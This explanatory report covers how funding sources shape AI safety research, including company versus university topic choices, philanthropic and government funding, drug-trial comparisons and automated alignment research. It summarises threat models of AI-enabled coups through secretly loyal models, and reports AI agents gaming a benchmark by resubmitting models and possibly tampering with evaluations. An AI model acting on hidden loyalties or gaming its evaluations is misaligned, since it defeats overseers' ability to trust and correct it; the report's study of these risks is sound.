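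Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examine that second danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that seizing a country has always required many helpers. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to sign and engineers can talk to journalists. If AI systems could do these people's work, a few leaders might no longer need their consent.

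Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or chief executive could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve one person, and it might continue to do so after the army or civil service began using it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI capabilities, such as planning and hacking, that let it outmanoeuvre everyone else. All three are easier if one project is far ahead, because nobody outside it has an equally capable system to detect or resist the attempt.

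Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on past cases. A coup would also require AI that was both clever and able to control weapons, money or positions of authority. But the first step, exclusive access, already existed in a mild form during Project Glasswing, which showed that a company can restrict an unusually powerful system to a small group for months. The arrangement was far from a conspiracy, since Anthropic chose its partners to protect the public and many of them compete with one another.

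In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that several organisations, though not necessarily everyone, have access to the strongest AI capabilities so that each can check the others. They also recommend that armies buy from more than one supplier, that rules stop AI systems from helping anyone take power illegally, and that independent experts search models for secret loyalties. Three to five strong developers might be enough to meet these recommendations and still be few enough for governments to inspect. Each developer beyond that probably adds less protection against a coup, but is also another organisation that could lose its model weights or release them carelessly.

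A government could keep frontier development to a few companies and still pay dozens of universities and nonprofit groups to study their models, at a tiny fraction of what a new competitor would cost. This would increase the number of people who could leak a secret, but most of the researchers could work on the developer's own machines without taking a copy of the weights. The experiment at Anthropic suggests that they would need access to both the weights and the training data to look for a concealed loyalty. At present, the company that owns the model usually decides whether they get that access.

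## How the source of funding affects safety research

The companies that build frontier models also pay for much of the research into the dangers of those models. This makes people less safe only if the funding influences which topics researchers choose or which findings they publish, developers or governments act differently as a result, and their actions lead to more harm. A funder can skew research without causing harm if nobody would have used the work that was left undone or unpublished.

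Researchers have mainly measured the first step, by comparing the topics of papers from companies and universities. Evidence on the later steps comes mostly from individual cases. Nobody appears to have measured whether a dollar from one kind of funder prevents more harm than a dollar from another.

### What companies and universities study

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, the researchers picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by topic.

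The companies' safety papers mainly covered testing and alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Most of this work examined models before release. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues see a commercial reason for the pattern. Only the companies have full records of how people use their products, and a record of biased or manipulative answers could help somebody sue them.

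Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These percentages are of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. The researchers identified the relevant papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "clinician" and "phishing", so they would have missed any that used none of the chosen words.

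The counts behind those totals are more mixed. The table shows them as shares of each group's papers, with credit for joint papers divided among the institutions involved.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| False statements and coding errors | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 0.4% | 0.4% |
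| Audits, standards and disclosure | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Universities lead mainly because they write more about medicine and misinformation. Without those two subjects, the companies' share would be slightly higher than the universities'. Companies were twice as likely as universities to study false statements and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. The company counts range from only 2 to 24 papers per subject, so chance could explain some of the differences.

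Companies also devoted a larger share of their research to safety, about 15 percent compared with 12 percent at the universities. These shares would be 18 and 13 percent if the data table's row for all generative AI research included the safety papers, but the table's numbers add up to 9,439 only if that row leaves them out. When the researchers had two AI models sort the papers on testing, the models classified only 15 to 35 percent as dealing seriously with what happens after release, and the share was similar for companies and universities.

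These figures support the claim that companies favour some topics over others. But companies and universities both wrote little about high-stakes uses, so the figures don't show that companies are simply careless and universities careful. The figures also cover only published work. A company may study medical errors in its chatbot and keep the results to itself, which could protect its own customers but no one else.

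The companies' choices may spread because other researchers cite their papers more, an average of 78 times each compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Strauss and colleagues also blame the gaps partly on a philosophy that puts the risk of human extinction above present harms, and they think this philosophy has spread from companies to universities. If they are right, changing who pays would not necessarily change the topics, because a charity that shared the philosophy might fund the same work.

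### Earlier evidence of narrowing

Klinger and colleagues first posted their study in 2020, before chatbots made AI research so commercially valuable, and it is now mainly useful as history. Their method was more thorough than counting keywords. They used software to find several hundred topics in the abstracts of AI papers from a large public repository, then measured how varied the topics were.

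They used three kinds of measure. One is based on how evenly papers are spread across topics, and another on how different the topics are from one another. The third, called the Rao-Stirling index, combines the two:

diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of topic 1 × share of topic 2 × distance between them)

Suppose a field has two topics at a distance of 0.8, each with half the papers. Counting the pair in both orders gives a score of 0.40. If one topic grows to 90 percent of the papers, the score falls to 0.14, even though researchers still work on both.

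By most of these measures, the variety of AI research increased greatly after 2012 but stopped increasing around 2017. Klinger and colleagues then compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors. The company papers were less varied on every measure. Companies wrote disproportionately about advertising, product recommendations and computer hardware, while universities wrote more about health, law and ethics. But companies also specialised in adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), a topic important for safety.

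The evidence was weaker when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each one published. Of their 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations, 15 suggested that companies' research was narrower, but only five were clearly distinguishable from zero. Four leading American universities (MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford) were among the organisations with the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft, although these estimates were also very uncertain.

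Leading universities also worked with companies most often, and 60 percent of all company papers had at least one university author. The universities may have adopted the companies' interests, both may have chosen the same popular topics, or companies may have sought out universities that already worked on those topics. Klinger and colleagues call their study descriptive and do not claim to know which explanation is right.

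A later study gives them limited support. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgments, which are a more direct measure of funding than where the authors worked. Companies funded 11 percent of the papers in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, the last year of the data. The true shares are probably higher, since some authors forget to name their funders.

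For each type of funding, Gnewuch and Ruas measured the share of citations that went to the ten fields company-funded papers cited most. The share was 77 percent for company-funded papers, 75 percent for those with public or charitable funding and 72 percent for those with no declared funding. The company-funded papers therefore drew on a slightly narrower range of work, but the comparison probably exaggerates the gap because the ten fields were chosen based on those papers' citations.

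The study's title also calls company-funded papers insular, because they cite one another more than other papers cite them. But papers with other kinds of funding favour their own group even more. Company-funded papers attract more citations, but the type of funding explains little of the variation in citation counts. Gnewuch and Ruas report that it explains 13.3 percent, but they appear to have misread a correlation of 0.133, which corresponds to less than 2 percent.

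Neither study covers safety research separately, and both end before most of the commercial boom. Together with the newer figures from Strauss and colleagues, they make it likely that company research covers a somewhat narrower range of topics, but they cannot show how much of the difference company funding caused.

### Who pays for safety research

Nobody publishes a complete account of spending on AI safety. The leading companies probably spend the most, but they do not disclose how much of their research budget goes to safety. Their commitments can also be short-lived. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share.

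Outside the companies, one philanthropic group has unusual influence. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the two organisations provide a "concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, but gives no percentage. It estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security.

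When one donor is this important, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving says it was slow to recognise that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and is glad that a smaller fund was already paying for some of this work. Good Ventures also declines some projects that its advisers consider excellent. For instance, it may not be a good match for some conservative AI policy groups.

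Many grantees want most of their money to come from other donors. If a group caps Good Ventures' share at half its budget, each new dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. The cap also makes cuts worse, because a group that loses $100,000 from another donor may have to give up $100,000 from Good Ventures as well.

Philanthropic money can also have ties to the technology industry. Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures, co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. This does not show that the foundation favours either company, but a university that replaces a company grant with one from Good Ventures still relies on wealth from the technology industry.

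Coefficient Giving's grants offer some of the best evidence that safety research changes what developers do. The funder paid for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and supported LAB-Bench, a test of knowledge useful in biology laboratories. Evaluators now use both to check frontier models before release. It also supported Redwood Research's early work on controlling models that try to evade safeguards, which AISI has since taken up. Coefficient Giving selected these successes to publicize while looking for new donors, so they are weak evidence about the average grant. It is also unclear how much harm the tests have prevented.

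Governments have much more money than charities but spend little of it on AI safety. Chesterman and Loy report that the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone, and only part of the government money was for safety. The administration's proposed cut to the National Science Foundation's AI funding could reduce such support further.

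Britain's AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research around the world, and by early 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million. It combines public money with contributions from charities and companies, including Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI. Having a government institute choose which research to fund can protect researchers from a company that wants to choose its own critics. But the companies can still decline to contribute again, which may matter if the programme comes to rely on their money.

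### What the money allows

The amount of funding and its terms can influence researchers' methods as well as their topics. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more studies with human participants than they did. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of funding.

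After losing a grant, one researcher had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI. Another estimated that a paper based only on computational experiments cost less than $1,000, though this probably leaves out salaries. At those prices, the money for the abandoned study could pay for 300 computational papers, so funders who judge grants by the number of papers they produce will tend to favor computational work.

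This preference can leave important questions unanswered. A benchmark can measure how often a chatbot flatters its user, but only a study of real users can show whether the flattery makes them worse at decisions. Money only partly explains the preference. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers valued human studies less than social researchers did, and that some had supervisors who discouraged such work. Larger grants might not change those attitudes.

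A funder can also restrict what researchers publish. Strauss and colleagues say that companies typically give academic partners very limited access and require approval before publication. OpenAI had a similar right of approval over METR's report on GPT-5. Klinger and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Google opposed a paper by some of its own staff on the dangers of large language models. The dispute ended with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of Google's leading ethics researchers, leaving the company. The paper was still published in 2021 and became widely known, but other Google employees may have learned to avoid such topics.

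Nobody knows how often companies stop papers early, because outsiders rarely learn of those papers. Strauss and colleagues counted noticeably fewer Google DeepMind papers in 2024 than in 2023. The company may have been protecting commercial secrets or moving staff to its products. Either would leave outside safety researchers with less information, even if the company wasn't suppressing bad news.

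### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence on how sponsors affect research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funding source. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27 percent more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions about 34 percent more often.

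The company-funded drug trials did not generally score worse than other trials on the usual checks of quality. A sponsor can follow the rules and still get a flattering result, for example by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's or by not publishing a disappointing trial. So a sponsor may also influence AI researchers who follow good scientific practice.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), Tamar Oostrom found that psychiatric drugs looked considerably more effective when their own manufacturers paid for the trials. Oostrom compared trials in which different sponsors had tested the same drug against the same alternatives, which largely rules out the possibility that companies simply sponsor better drugs. Unpublished trials explained much of the difference, which shrank as rules requiring researchers to register trials before starting them became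 more common.

When a developer tests its own model and reports whether it is safe, the evaluation resembles a drug trial run by the drug's manufacturer. The developer profits from a good result, chooses the test and usually decides whether to publish. Announcing every evaluation when it begins would be equivalent to registering a drug trial.

The comparison is much weaker for other safety research. A drug trial tests whether a particular treatment works, so a reader can tell which result the manufacturer would prefer. Much AI safety research examines how a danger arises or how to reduce it. A developer may even gain from an alarming result, which can make its model seem powerful or help it argue for rules that burden competitors. Funding can therefore bias AI research in either direction, and nobody has estimated the size of the effect as Lundh and colleagues did for medicine.

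Research on consumer harms may be a closer parallel for how funding affects which topics get studied. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how firearm lobbies emphasised mental health over access to guns and fossil fuel companies sponsored work on people's carbon footprints. The research could be sound, but it shifted attention from the product to its users. An AI company could do something similar by paying for many studies of criminals who misuse chatbots and few of how its own design choices affect ordinary users.

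Social media research offers some evidence of this pattern. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49 percent of prominent papers had ties to industry. These ties were especially common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. There were also almost twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on how the platforms work. The researchers say the results are consistent with companies redirecting attention but do not prove it.

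### When AI does the safety research

Grants pay mostly for people's time, so they may matter less if AI systems can do the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, one known fault at a time and up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it. The ten faults included deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests.

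The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model with it for about 30 minutes and tried again after seeing the score. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. Closing 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark, 60 percent on another and none on a third scores zero, while an ordinary average would give 50 percent. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

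The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents outperformed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not improve it after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts.

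Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960 per fault, or about $6,700 for those seven faults. The 30 human ideas would have cost up to $36,000. The agents' figure excludes the cost of their graphics chips and of the AI systems that supervised them, but a university group could still afford such an experiment on a modest grant. The group would not need special access either, because the small models are open, Anthropic sells access to Claude, and Chen and colleagues published their code.

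No grant would have let an outsider run another experiment, because only Anthropic had the model it required. The researchers had a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour test to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had tuned its work to that same test, so the result probably overstates how much of the real alignment training it matched.

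Access to models therefore matters more than grants for fixing known faults in unreleased models. People and grants still matter a great deal for faults that nobody has learned to measure. The agents needed benchmarks to check whether a method worked, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare faults may have none. Many of the subjects that Strauss and colleagues found neglected, such as how AI affects patients or people's relationships, are also hard to measure with a quick score. Automated research could widen the gap by making the topics that companies favour even cheaper to study.

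Other people's published research also seems to have helped the agents. On one fault, removing their initial literature review lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. When the five agents could no longer read one another's results, the share fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each test was a single run, so the differences could be due to chance. If they hold up, openness will remain valuable when machines do the research, and companies will benefit from studies that universities and charities paid for.

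The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs that did not. A funder might therefore do better to pay people to find new faults and build tests for them than to pay for more ideas about familiar ones. Outsiders would also be useful for checking the agents' work. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance. They warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might tamper with the evaluation itself.

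### Separating cause from selection

Funding sources and research topics can be correlated even if funding never changes what anyone studies. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year, 50 of them on alignment and 50 on AI in hospitals. If a company hires 20 of the alignment researchers and nobody changes topic, all of the company's papers will be about alignment, compared with 38 percent of everyone else's.

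The company can still change the field by choosing which researchers to support, without asking any of them for a favourable result. If its computers let each of its 20 researchers write two papers a year, alignment's share of all papers rises from 50 to 58 percent. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* adds that researchers with industry support may rise to senior positions, where their interests have more influence.

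To separate the two effects, a researcher would need a sudden change in funding that was unrelated to what the recipients were studying. No study of AI safety research appears to have used such a change. Other fields provide some clues. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used grants from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. Even a small change of direction required a lot of money, which suggests that funders often get the topics they want by choosing scientists who already study them.

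In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Tania Babina and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when federal funding for a narrow field suddenly fell. Affected researchers at 22 American universities published less but patented more, and companies more often owned the patents. Private money replaced part of the lost funding. This is fairly good evidence that the source of funding can change how openly researchers share their results. However, the study covers many sciences, and patents matter much less in AI safety than in medicine or engineering.

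When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable Future Fund suddenly stopped paying the AI safety projects it had supported, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. A study could compare groups that lost this funding with similar groups that had other donors, and see which ones changed topic, joined a company or closed. The National Science Foundation's grant cancellations in 2025 would be less useful to study, because officials chose some of the grants to cancel by subject.

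Funders could also produce evidence by awarding grants by lottery. If a funder received 200 good applications and had money for 100, choosing the winners at random would create two comparable groups. Comparing them would show whether a grant changes what people study and publish. To test whether the source of the money matters, a company and a public agency would have to draw their winners at random from the same pool of applicants, and the company would have to commit to funding even those it would rather turn down.
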